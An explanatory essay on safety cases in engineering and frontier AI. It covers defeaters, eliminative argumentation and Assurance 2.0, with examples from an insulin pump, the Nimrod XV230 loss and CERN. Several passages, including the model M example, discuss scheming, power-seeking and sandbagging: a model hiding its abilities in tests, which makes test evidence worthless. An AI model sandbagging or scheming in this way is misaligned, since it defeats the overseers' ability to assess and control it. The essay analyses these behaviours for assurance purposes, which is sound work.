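# Defeaters and conceptual arguments in AI safety cases

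## Safety cases and conceptual arguments

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A manufacturer or operator usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start a reactor or put an aircraft into service, and a regulator or another reviewer judges whether the argument holds. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Offshore oil production and the railways adopted them after their own disasters in the late 1980s, and builders of high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

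Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies by which they manage severe risks. Safety cases are attractive partly because they are flexible. The regulator sets a goal and leaves the developer to argue that the system meets it, which suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. The developer also bears the burden of proof. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. It is less clear how well safety cases work in practice. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look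 sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they help.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the whole case has to establish. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses the example of an insulin infusion pump that is claimed to be "adequately safe for routine use". He specifies the pump by its design document and routine use by the user's guide, and he defines "adequately safe" to mean that the manufacturer has reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Defining these terms is harder for AI. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

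Below the top-level claim come smaller claims, and below those the evidence. Claims, Argument, Evidence, or CAE, is a notation that links each claim to its support through an explicit argument step. Hawkins draws his pump in a different notation, but one branch of such a case might look like this in CAE, with an invented limiter and an invented test:

- Claim: in routine use, the pump does not bring a patient's blood sugar below the safe minimum.
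- Argument: the pump can do that only by delivering too much insulin, and a mechanical limiter blocks any dose larger than the prescribed one.
- Evidence: records of bench tests in which the limiter blocked every excessive dose.

The middle line is easy to leave out because the other two seem to connect without it. But the bench tests are evidence about blood sugar only if the middle line is true, and it can be false even when the tests are perfect. If a nurse loads insulin at double strength, the limiter will let through the correct volume, which will contain twice the intended dose. Feakins and colleagues find the same omission in one published CAE framework for AI, where no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

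Even in a complete safety case, the evidence makes the claims probable but does not prove them. Some methods require the developer to record each reason for doubt as a "defeater" and then resolve it.

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Hawkins lists three for the pump and its patient: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A risk pathway is the sequence of steps by which a hazard could lead to harm. For example, blood sugar drops during the night, no alarm sounds, nobody wakes, and the patient falls into a coma. Safety engineers distinguish both from risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

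There is no agreed list of hazards for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any model that has one, or only in a model that could do billions of dollars of damage by pursuing it. The pathways from a hazard to harm also multiply quickly. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, the harm might come through a criminal who pays for access, or through the model acting without anyone's instructions.

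### Inability, control and alignment

Frontier AI developers can try to block these pathways at different points. In an inability argument, they argue that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, they accept that it might be able to, but argue that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it if it tried. In an alignment argument, they argue that the system would not try.

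Buhl and colleagues thought that safety cases for the models of 2024 could rest on the models' inability to cause a catastrophe, since developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities. In their sketch, they divide this claim into red lines, which are capabilities the model must not have, and use test results to show that the model does not reach any of them. They do not say that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. For significantly more dangerous models, they expected developers to argue from safeguards, or to argue that the system would not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

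Evidence gets harder to collect as a safety case moves from arguing that a model is unable to cause harm towards arguing that it is aligned. A tester can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. But tests can only partly establish a model's dispositions, such as whether it would attack its own developer given an opportunity that no tester has thought to stage. People on both sides of the question rely on reasoning for the rest.

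### What makes an argument conceptual

A conceptual argument is an argument about how AI systems will behave that rests on general premises rather than on tests of a particular system. For example, someone might reason that money and computing power help with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek them.

A test result is a record of what one system did under stated conditions. If a model had 500 chances to copy itself to an outside server and took none of them, the result covers only those 500 occasions. Any conclusion about the next occasion, or about the next model, requires a further argument, which may well be conceptual.

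A validated engineering model, such as a simulation or a set of equations, is as general as a conceptual argument, but engineers have compared its predictions with measurements and know over what range the two agree. An engineer who simulates heat flow through an engine bay can cite such comparisons. No one can yet do the same for a theory of how advanced AI systems acquire their goals, or at least no one has tested such a theory well enough to know the range over which it holds.

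Expert opinion, by contrast, takes its weight from the expert. If a survey found that most researchers thought some behaviour likely, the weight of that finding would depend on how good their judgement is on that kind of question. If the researchers also published their reasons, those reasons would form a conceptual argument, and a reader who had never heard of them could challenge each premise on its merits.

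These borders are not sharp. Experiments can support a general premise, and an argument with enough experimental support starts to resemble a theory under test. Conceptual arguments can also be part of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues observe that the vast majority of analyses in the literature on AI safety cases are qualitative, with researchers reasoning about how likely misalignment is. They also note that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments.

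The most important conceptual arguments here concern power-seeking and scheming. Power-seeking is gaining resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with many different goals. Scheming is pursuing goals the developer did not intend while hiding one's aims or abilities. A system could seek power openly, or scheme towards a goal that needs little power, so an argument for one behaviour is not automatically an argument for the other. Scheming is a particular problem for a safety case because a scheming model would have a reason to look harmless in the tests that provide the case's evidence.

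### Confirmation bias and the loss of Nimrod XV230

People who write a safety case normally hope the case will succeed. Hawkins describes confirmation bias as looking for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached and tending to ignore anything that might contradict it. The example safety engineers cite most often involves a British military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to look into the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

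BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence compiled the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how they handled the fatal hazard, numbered H73. BAE Systems never properly assessed H73 and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of all hazards open and did not tell its customer how much work remained. The ministry's team then worked through the outstanding risks and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that an explosion in that bay had been recorded as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

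The danger was therefore on the list, but the people responsible for the list dealt with it badly. Haddon-Cave traced this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. There was evidence against this assumption. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no alarm, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared.

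The case is a slightly untidy example of confirmation bias, because Haddon-Cave also blames budget cuts, rushed work and BAE Systems' silence about the open hazards. Any of these could have ruined a safety case even if its compilers had no bias. But he found the same habit in military safety cases generally. One of the twelve shortcomings he lists is that their writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have been examining why its hazards might make it unsafe. He wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" for that reason, but Feakins and colleagues report that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, considered risk cases and rejected them.

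Anyone with the Nimrod's drawings could have reasoned that fuel systems leak, that the pipe was hot enough to ignite fuel, and that the two shared a compartment. That reasoning did not require a fire to have happened first, and it deserved more weight than thirty years without one. A conceptual argument about AI can likewise warn of something that no one has yet observed in the system at hand. However, its premises about what advanced AI systems will want are disputed, whereas engineers can measure how hot a pipe must be to ignite fuel.

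Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, recommends in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the people who assess a system try to show that it is unsafe rather than safe. She has also argued for prescribed procedures, writing in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that a developer who must follow a fixed process does not get to select which information goes to the regulator. Defenders of safety cases reject some of her criticisms, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count the risk of confirmation bias among the credible ones. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias may be impossible to produce.

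AI developers have some reason to worry about this. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier models mostly justify a release after development has finished, and Hawkins warns that starting a safety case this late adds to the pressure to show that the system is safe. By then the developer has paid for the training run and wants to release the model.

Suppose a reviewer follows Leveson's advice and looks for reasons to think a frontier model is unsafe. The test results look good, and the best reason the reviewer finds is a conceptual argument that systems of its kind may scheme. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) separates hazards to the system from defeaters to the argument. The scheming argument could plausibly count as either, since it describes a behaviour that could lead to harm and also gives a reason to distrust the test results. A safety case may never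 be finished if the developer has to answer every doubt that someone can reason their way to. But a model that hides its aims will pass if the developer can dismiss such doubts until a test confirms them. The developer may also want to use conceptual reasoning to support the case, for instance by arguing that a model with no lasting goals has nothing to scheme for. Does an argument about scheming belong only among the doubts in a safety case, or also among the supports?

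## Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or an inference in a safety case. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock's work on defeasible reasoning, which gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a good reason to believe it is red. If the owner says she painted it white, her statement is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If a red lamp is shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but a white wall would look red too, so its appearance is no longer a good reason to believe it is red. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

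Safety engineers also describe undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence is unreliable. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), illustrate all three types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false, so the defeater is rebutting. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false, so the defeater is undermining. If Tweety is a chick from a species that flies, the premise is true but does not settle whether Tweety can fly yet, so the defeater is undercutting.

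An argument can fail even though its conclusion is true, so a safety case can fail even though the system is safe. A reviewer who finds a defeater has not necessarily found anything wrong with the system.

### Defeaters and hazards

A defeater is a doubt about an argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) likens a defeater's role in an argument to a hazard's role in a system, although a hazard is a fact about the system rather than a doubt.

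In the insulin pump example, low blood sugar is a hazard whether or not anyone has written a safety case. A fault in the instrument that recorded the bench tests is a defeater, because the records no longer show that the limiter works, but it is not a hazard, because it does not make the pump any more dangerous. Double-strength insulin is both, because it endangers the patient and breaks the inference from a working limiter to a safe dose.

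Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater, since it would contradict a claim that the system is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a defeater may also reveal a hazard that nobody had considered.

A developer who records scheming only as a hazard, and not also as a defeater, might rate it as improbable because the model behaved well in every test. That reasoning would be circular, because the possibility of scheming is a reason to doubt the test results.

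### A worked example: model M

Suppose a developer claims that model M cannot do X, where X is a dangerous task such as breaking into a well-defended company network. Testers gave M 50 attempts at X on a simulated network, and their scoring program recorded 50 failures. The argument step is that a model which fails this test cannot do X. Each part of this small safety case has a fairly obvious defeater:

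- Against the claim (rebutting): unless the deployed version of M comes with a tool that supplies the skill it lacks.
- Against the evidence (undermining): but the scoring program is faulty and recorded successes as failures.
- Against the inference (undercutting): unless M was sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test.

M might have failed because it is bad at spotting software flaws, while the product customers buy includes a scanner that spots them. The testers scored every attempt correctly, but M can do X with the scanner. The developer could make the claim true by restricting it to M without tools, but it would then be of little use because customers will not use M without tools.

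The faulty scorer is the easiest problem to deal with. The testers can read the 50 transcripts and see whether M ever got into the network.

Sandbagging is much harder to rule out. The transcripts are genuine and M did fail, but its failures do not show whether it would succeed if it tried. Even if M held back, it might have been unable to do the task anyway. Running the same test 5,000 more times would not help, because an incapable model and a sandbagging one could produce the same record of failures. The developer needs different evidence, such as results after further training that draws out whatever ability M has.

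### From Bacon to safety cases

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing the reasons it could be false and ruling them out one by one. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 ridiculed induction that merely lists positive instances. Bacon thought that a generalisation gains support by holding in many different relevant circumstances, and that a single counterexample refutes it.

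In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a way of grading hypotheses. One of his examples was Karl von Frisch's test of whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch checked whether bees would return to a source of sugar he had placed on blue cardboard. The bees might have been recognising the shape or smell of the food source instead, so he varied those too. Each variation that the hypothesis survives removes a rival explanation. Repeating a test might expose a mistake in the earlier result, but it does not raise the grade in Cohen's scheme, because it cannot show that the hypothesis holds in a new kind of circumstance.

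Cohen wrote the grade as i|n, where n is the number of tests and i is the last one the hypothesis passed. He ordered the tests so that the variable most likely to falsify a hypothesis came first, and each later test added a variable to those already varied. A hypothesis that passed test 4 had therefore survived everything in test 3 as well.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought this way of thinking to safety cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They followed it with the short paper on eliminative induction in 2013 and a longer report in 2015, in which they called the complete method eliminative argumentation. In their version, defeaters take the place of Cohen's tests.

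### How the method works

Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate the method on a medical device with a keypad. The claim is that the manufacturer has mitigated the entry errors the keypad's design could cause. The analyst starts by asking what would make this claim false and identifies three design errors. A user might press two keys at once, different users might read the markings differently, or a single press might register twice. The rest of the argument has to show that none of these is a serious problem.

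The analyst also writes down the inference rule, which people who write safety cases often leave implicit. In this example, the rule is that if the manufacturer has mitigated every design error on the list, it has mitigated the entry errors that the keypad could cause. An undercutting defeater for this rule is that the list may omit a relevant design error.

The analyst draws the argument as a diagram called a confidence map, with rectangles for claims and inference rules and red octagons for defeaters. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless" and undermining defeaters begin with "But", as in the model M example.

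Then the analyst takes each smaller claim and does the same again. One of them is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. Two things could cast doubt on it: experts might find an ambiguity when they study the design, or users might make errors because of one. The manufacturer has an answer to each, in the form of an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs of user trials that show no errors. But these answers have defeaters too:

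| Evidence | Defeater | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | But the experts reviewed a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Expert review | Unless the review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| User logs | But the logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| User logs | Unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
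| User logs | Unless the users were atypical | Undercutting | Open |
| User logs | Unless the conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | Open |

An analyst may end a line of doubt on reaching a claim so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. For example, the analyst answers the doubt about the review process by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practice for studies of this kind, and marks that claim as needing no further support. According to Graydon, the 2015 version of the method has two such marks. "Assumed OK" means that raising another doubt seems unproductive, and "is OK" means that an inference rule is a tautology and so cannot fail. A reviewer who disagrees can challenge either mark.

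The branch about keypad markings contains eight defeaters, but the six specific ones in the table replace the two general ones, so Goodenough and colleagues count only those six. Four of the six have been eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|6, which they read as "four out of six". They stress that this is not a fraction and has little to do with probability. A probability of zero would mean that the claim is false, while 0|6 would mean only that nobody had eliminated any of the doubts yet.

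Suppose the testers read model M's transcripts and find 50 genuine failures. They then repeat the test with the tools customers will have, and M fails again. These checks rule out the faulty scorer and the deployment tool, so two of the three defeaters are eliminated, written 2|3, and sandbagging is still open.

Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test result means nothing until someone explains which doubt it removes. If M fails the original test another 500 times, the developer has more results but no more confidence.

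However, they allow an analyst to remove a doubt by argument as well as by evidence. In principle, the developer could answer the sandbagging defeater with conceptual reasoning, for instance that M has no lasting goals and so has no reason to hide what it can do. That reasoning would go on the map, and anyone could then attach defeaters to it. In eliminative argumentation, a conceptual argument can therefore raise a doubt about a claim or support the claim by removing one, provided that the supporting argument survives the doubts raised against it.

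### Missing, unequal and endless doubts

The list of defeaters may be incomplete. A developer who lists three doubts and removes all three can report 3|3, even though a fourth that nobody thought of may later cause an accident. Goodenough and colleagues address this by treating incompleteness as a defeater itself, as they did for the keypad. To remove that defeater, the analyst has to defend the search for design errors, and a reviewer who knows of a missing error can add it to the map.

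This records the problem honestly, but it does not identify the missing doubt. It also works much better in some fields than in others. Cohen assumed that each field of enquiry has an established list of relevant variables, each of which can falsify at least one generalisation in that field. Keypad designers may have something close to this after decades of observing keying errors. AI developers do not even have an agreed list of hazards, so for a claim like "model M cannot do X", the doubt about missing defeaters is likely to remain unresolved.

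Graydon, who worked at NASA, is more worried about the counting. He imagines a claim, supported by test results, that some software meets a safety requirement. One defeater is that the testers tested the wrong version. Another is that random errors in a computer's memory corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Ruling out either one gives 1|2, but a developer who had ruled out only the memory errors would have almost no reason for confidence.

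The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the doubts. In the model M example, the testers could split the faulty scorer into three defeaters: the program may have looked in the wrong folder, stopped the clock too early, or recorded crashes as failures. If they remove all three, the count is 4|5 instead of 2|3, although they have learned nothing new and sandbagging is as much of a problem as before. Graydon describes a similar example from the 2012 report, in which the same gap in test coverage gives either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code.

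Goodenough and colleagues were aware of this. They reply that a developer would not pad the list with trivial doubts, just as nobody would try to improve a safety case by adding extremely unlikely and harmless hazards. They also advise readers to look at how many doubts remain rather than the proportion eliminated. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. Most defeaters may be similar enough in weight that this doesn't matter, but he found no study that tested whether they are.

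Cohen's own scheme did not have this problem because he did not count doubts. He ranked hypotheses of the same kind against the same ordered series of tests, and he explicitly rejected a universal count, partly because some variables are much better than others at exposing false hypotheses. Graydon therefore recommends that Cohen's term, "Baconian probability", no longer be used for the newer measure.

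The count also doesn't show when one doubt bears on another. The testers eliminated the deployment tool defeater by running M with the tool and seeing M fail. But if M was sandbagging in the original test, it was probably sandbagging in this one too. The open defeater therefore casts doubt on one of the two that the testers thought they had eliminated, yet the score is still 2|3. It seems best to keep the list of defeaters and ignore the number. Goodenough and colleagues come fairly close to saying so, since they do not find the denominator very interesting and are mainly concerned with the doubts that remain.

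The hardest objection for AI is that someone can always invent another doubt. For example, a critic could doubt a sound review because the reviewers may have been tired, then doubt the record of their working hours because it may have been forged. Goodenough and colleagues concede that this is possible in principle and that it disturbs most people when they first encounter the method. They point out that every safety case can be revised when new information turns up, and that its writers always stop looking for doubts at some point. Their method requires the writers to mark where they stopped, so that a reviewer can disagree.

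Reviewers can also ask that a doubt be specific. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, contrasts two defeaters for the safety case of an adaptive cruise control system, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The first, that an unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims, is too vague to act on. An engineer can investigate the second, which is that the safety case does not consider incorrect inputs from the sensors, an omission that could make the objectives of a particular set of tests incomplete.

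This test filters out idle doubts, but the doubt about sandbagging passes easily because it identifies a specific inference and includes a reason that inference might fail. The stopping rule then depends on agreement about whether the doubt is credible, and that agreement may not exist. Most engineers would agree that a review that followed accepted practice needs no further defence, but researchers who have thought hard about scheming disagree about how seriously to take it. One analyst could therefore mark the sandbagging defeater "assumed OK" while another called it fatal. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has stricter rules about when a doubt is settled, but it also relies on people to judge which doubts are credible.

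### The method in use

BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical machines, used eliminative induction when it sought certification for that product in 2018. The company had prepared six earlier assurance cases for it with other methods, and concluded that the new approach "certainly appears to ensure that the Assurance Case is more honest". This is a vendor's assessment of its own work. The auditors had also accepted all six earlier cases, so certification does not show that the new method is better.

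Engineers have also applied the method to air traffic control. *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues) describes part of a safety case that grew out of Raytheon Canada's work on an air traffic system for Nav Canada, the country's civil air navigation operator. The claim is that no two aircraft in the controlled airspace share an identification code for longer than a tolerable number of seconds. One defeater is that an aircraft might enter the airspace with a code already in use and not receive a new one in time. Another is that a communications error might garble a code and go uncorrected for too long.

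The largest example they describe is the safety case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The system monitors the accelerator and dumps the beam before unstable particles can damage the machine. Its safety case, which dates from 2023, has 509 nodes, including 105 potential defeaters. One claim is that after the system withdraws permission for the beam, the signal reaches the dumping equipment in under 100 microseconds. Four defeaters attack this claim:

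- damage to the signal loop interferes with the transmission
- a power failure stops the signal
- the warning of high beam loss does not reach a controller within 70 microseconds
- the transmission takes 100 microseconds or more

The last of these merely denies the claim, so the engineers would have listed it whatever they knew about the collider. The other three describe particular ways in which the signal could be late or lost, so an engineer could check for them. The total of 105 defeaters therefore shows that the method can cope with a large system, but not how many of them the engineers learned something from.

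Finding defeaters is slow, and the people who wrote a safety case are badly placed to attack it. Several groups have therefore tried using language models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) begins by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated its answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model was best on questions about how the parts of the notation connect, and weaker on what the parts mean.

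Finding good defeaters was much harder than knowing the notation. In their later study, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues took nine fragments of published safety cases, eight from CERN and one from the air traffic system, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to supply the defeaters. They ran the experiment four times, once for each combination of including or omitting a worked example and a description of the system. Two assessors with at least two years' experience of the method rated how reasonable the defeaters were, again from 1 (best) to 5. The average was 4.72, close to "unreasonable", with neither an example nor a description, and 2.94, or "moderately reasonable", with an example alone. With both, it was 3.89, worse than with the example alone.

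Nine fragments from two safety cases are too few to explain that last result, and the assessors agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers also note that GPT-4 Turbo might have seen the original safety cases in training, which would have inflated its scores. The model dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current ones.

Viger, at the University of Toronto, reports better results from a different set-up. Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a language model had generated, and eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. Of the generated defeaters, about 52% identified concretely what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. Six of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the technique into its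 own assurance case software, so an independent replication would be welcome.

Viger's user study is also relevant to the objection about incomplete lists. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the language model and about 23% came only from the practitioners. Each list therefore lacked defeaters that the other contained, and there is no reason to think the combined list was complete.

Viger argues that the technique is fairly safe because a model that makes things up creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each defeater, but engineers have to spend time on every false doubt, and a long generated list could lead them to think the search for defeaters is over.

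In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) at Iowa State University reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often too vaguely to be useful. Several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They derived 16 criteria for good documentation and turned them into a one-page form that covers what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded, including any remaining risk.

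One of their two case studies concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect and avoid other aircraft. One assumption in its safety case was that combining several sensors would provide redundancy. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can instead amplify their shared errors. The card also records that the proposed fix is not available on every airframe and that the defeater remains open. A conventional diagram might have shown all of this as a single red box. The other case study applies the form to a molecular program, in which engineers encode logic in strands of DNA.

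Gohar and colleagues present these as early demonstrations and leave studies with users to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out, misclassifies or selectively includes defeaters to make a safety case look robust. A form offers limited protection against this or neglect. For example, BAE Systems recorded the Nimrod's fatal hazard as "Open", but the aircraft still flew.

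None of these studies measured whether the method made a system safer, compared similar teams working with and without defeaters, or checked whether a defeater had changed a decision to release or operate a system. Even a modest experiment would help. Researchers could plant flaws in a safety case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and see whether the group that had to write down defeaters found more of the flaws.

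Even a good result might not carry over to claims like the one about model M. The doubts in these studies mostly concern failures that engineers know how to look for, such as a damaged cable, a late signal or a badly calibrated sensor. Unlike a collider, a sandbagging model would behave differently because someone is testing it.

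## Assurance 2.0 and the standard of no credible remaining doubt

A regulator cannot tell from a score such as 2|3 whether to accept a safety case. Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International in California, propose a stricter test. In *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), they ask the developer to keep working on the case until it is indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, but the developer must examine them and openly decide to accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance cases" because the method also covers properties other than safety, such as security.

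### A test borrowed from the theory of knowledge

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes the standard from philosophers' attempts to define knowledge. The traditional definition, which goes back to Plato, is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases in which a justified true belief does not seem to be knowledge. Rushby explains the problem with an older example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Alice has a normal reason for her belief, but she is right only by luck.

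Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, among others, responded by requiring the justification to be indefeasible, meaning that there is no further fact that would make the belief unjustified if the believer learned of it. Alice's justification fails this test because she would no longer be justified in her belief if she learned that the clock had stopped.

This definition soon had to be revised to count only defeaters that are not themselves defeated. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. His mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library, which would be a good reason to doubt what we saw. But his mother has dementia, and Tom has no twin. Her statement is a defeater, but her dementia defeats it.

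Philosophers still argue about the details, but Rushby does not need them to agree. Philosophers want to know when a belief amounts to knowledge, which requires the belief to be true. A reviewer cannot look up whether a reactor is safe and can only judge the reasons for thinking so, which is why Rushby uses indefeasibility to test justification rather than truth. Alice's argument would fail a review even though it was two o'clock, because she never considered whether the clock was working. A case could also pass the test and still be wrong.

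The philosophers' test requires that no defeating information exists. Rushby's more realistic version requires that "we cannot imagine any". People can apply this version, but the result depends on how well they can imagine defeaters. If Alice had never heard of a clock stopping, she could have met the standard. Rushby's remedy is a systematic search for defeaters by several reviewers with different points of view.

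### Deductive steps and side-claims

In an Assurance 2.0 case, the developer writes each argument step in ordinary language, but the step has to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. The philosopher Trudy Govier called this approach "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, because everyday arguments are usually looser. Rushby adopts the label "with pride". The premises are still only plausible, so the conclusion is too.

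In many safety cases, the smaller claims strongly suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that an inference of this kind is either fallacious or missing a premise, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. If developers cannot make the inference deductive, they have to acknowledge the remaining doubt in the case and deal with it explicitly.

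Assurance 2.0 limits an argument to five kinds of step. A developer can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate one value from others, or bring in evidence. This restriction prevents some common errors and helps reviewers see what each step has to achieve.

Most steps also need a side-claim, an extra premise that explains why the smaller claims are enough. As Rushby points out, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. If a developer argues that a system is safe because it handles each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list contains every hazard and that the analysts considered the hazards in combination as well as individually. The evidence for this might be that the analysts diligently followed an accepted method of hazard analysis.

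In the model M example, the developer argues that M cannot do X because it failed a test of X 50 times. As it stands, that step is not deductive. It becomes deductive with a side-claim:

- Top claim: M cannot do X.
- Smaller claim: M failed all 50 attempts at X.
- Side-claim: if M could do X, it would have succeeded at least once in those 50 attempts.

The two lower claims now guarantee the top one, but the side-claim could still be false, so the doubt about sandbagging has only moved there from the inference. Rushby expects this objection and answers that the move "is not a trick". A developer who writes down the side-claim has to defend it, whereas one who leaves the inference inconclusive never has to show how large the gap is.

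Rushby gives a similar answer to a problem that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised about scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, or any of endless other exceptions applies. If no one can list every exception for a metal bar, a developer can hardly expect to do so for an AI system. Rushby accepts that certainty is impossible and asks the developer to claim that the list is sufficient, give evidence for that claim, and let reviewers challenge it.

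### Evidence and theories

Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer to argue from evidence to a conclusion in two steps, first to a claim about "something measured" and then from that to a claim about "something useful". In their example from the Second World War, analysts counted bullet holes in American planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. These planes had all survived, so the counts showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended adding armour where these planes had the fewest holes. Adding it to the fuselage would have been a mistake in the second step, from damage to survival, even though the measurements were correct.

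There is the same gap between M's 50 failures and the claim that M is unable to do the task. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Fifty failures in a row would be surprising if M were capable and trying, but not if it were sandbagging. How strongly the failures support the claim therefore depends on how likely a capable M would be to sandbag.

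Rushby also distinguishes two ways evidence can fall short. With "graduated" defeat, the developer has the right kind of evidence but not enough of it, as when tests cover only part of a program. More work reduces the problem. With "noetic" defeat, the whole basis of the evidence is flawed, as when engineers tested a different version of the software from the one in the aircraft. Rushby wants developers to manage graduated defeaters and eliminate noetic ones. Sandbagging looks noetic, since it would make the 50 failures nearly worthless as evidence of inability, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a small deduction from an otherwise good result.

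Assurance 2.0 relies heavily on theories so that developers don't have to defend every step from scratch. A theory here is a self-contained account of why a kind of argument step is valid and when it applies. Bloomfield and Rushby sketch a theory of sound testing with three conditions: the scoring method works, the testers followed a sound procedure, and the software they tested is the software in use. The developer of M would find the faulty scorer covered by the first condition. Experts can review the theory once, and developers can then apply it in many cases by showing that its conditions hold.

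For highly critical systems, Rushby recommends building on methods that have a record of success. He notes that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the highest level of the industry's software guidelines. The developer of M would need a theory of when a model's failure on a test shows that it lacks the ability, including how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. Engineers could write such a theory now, but it would have no comparable record.

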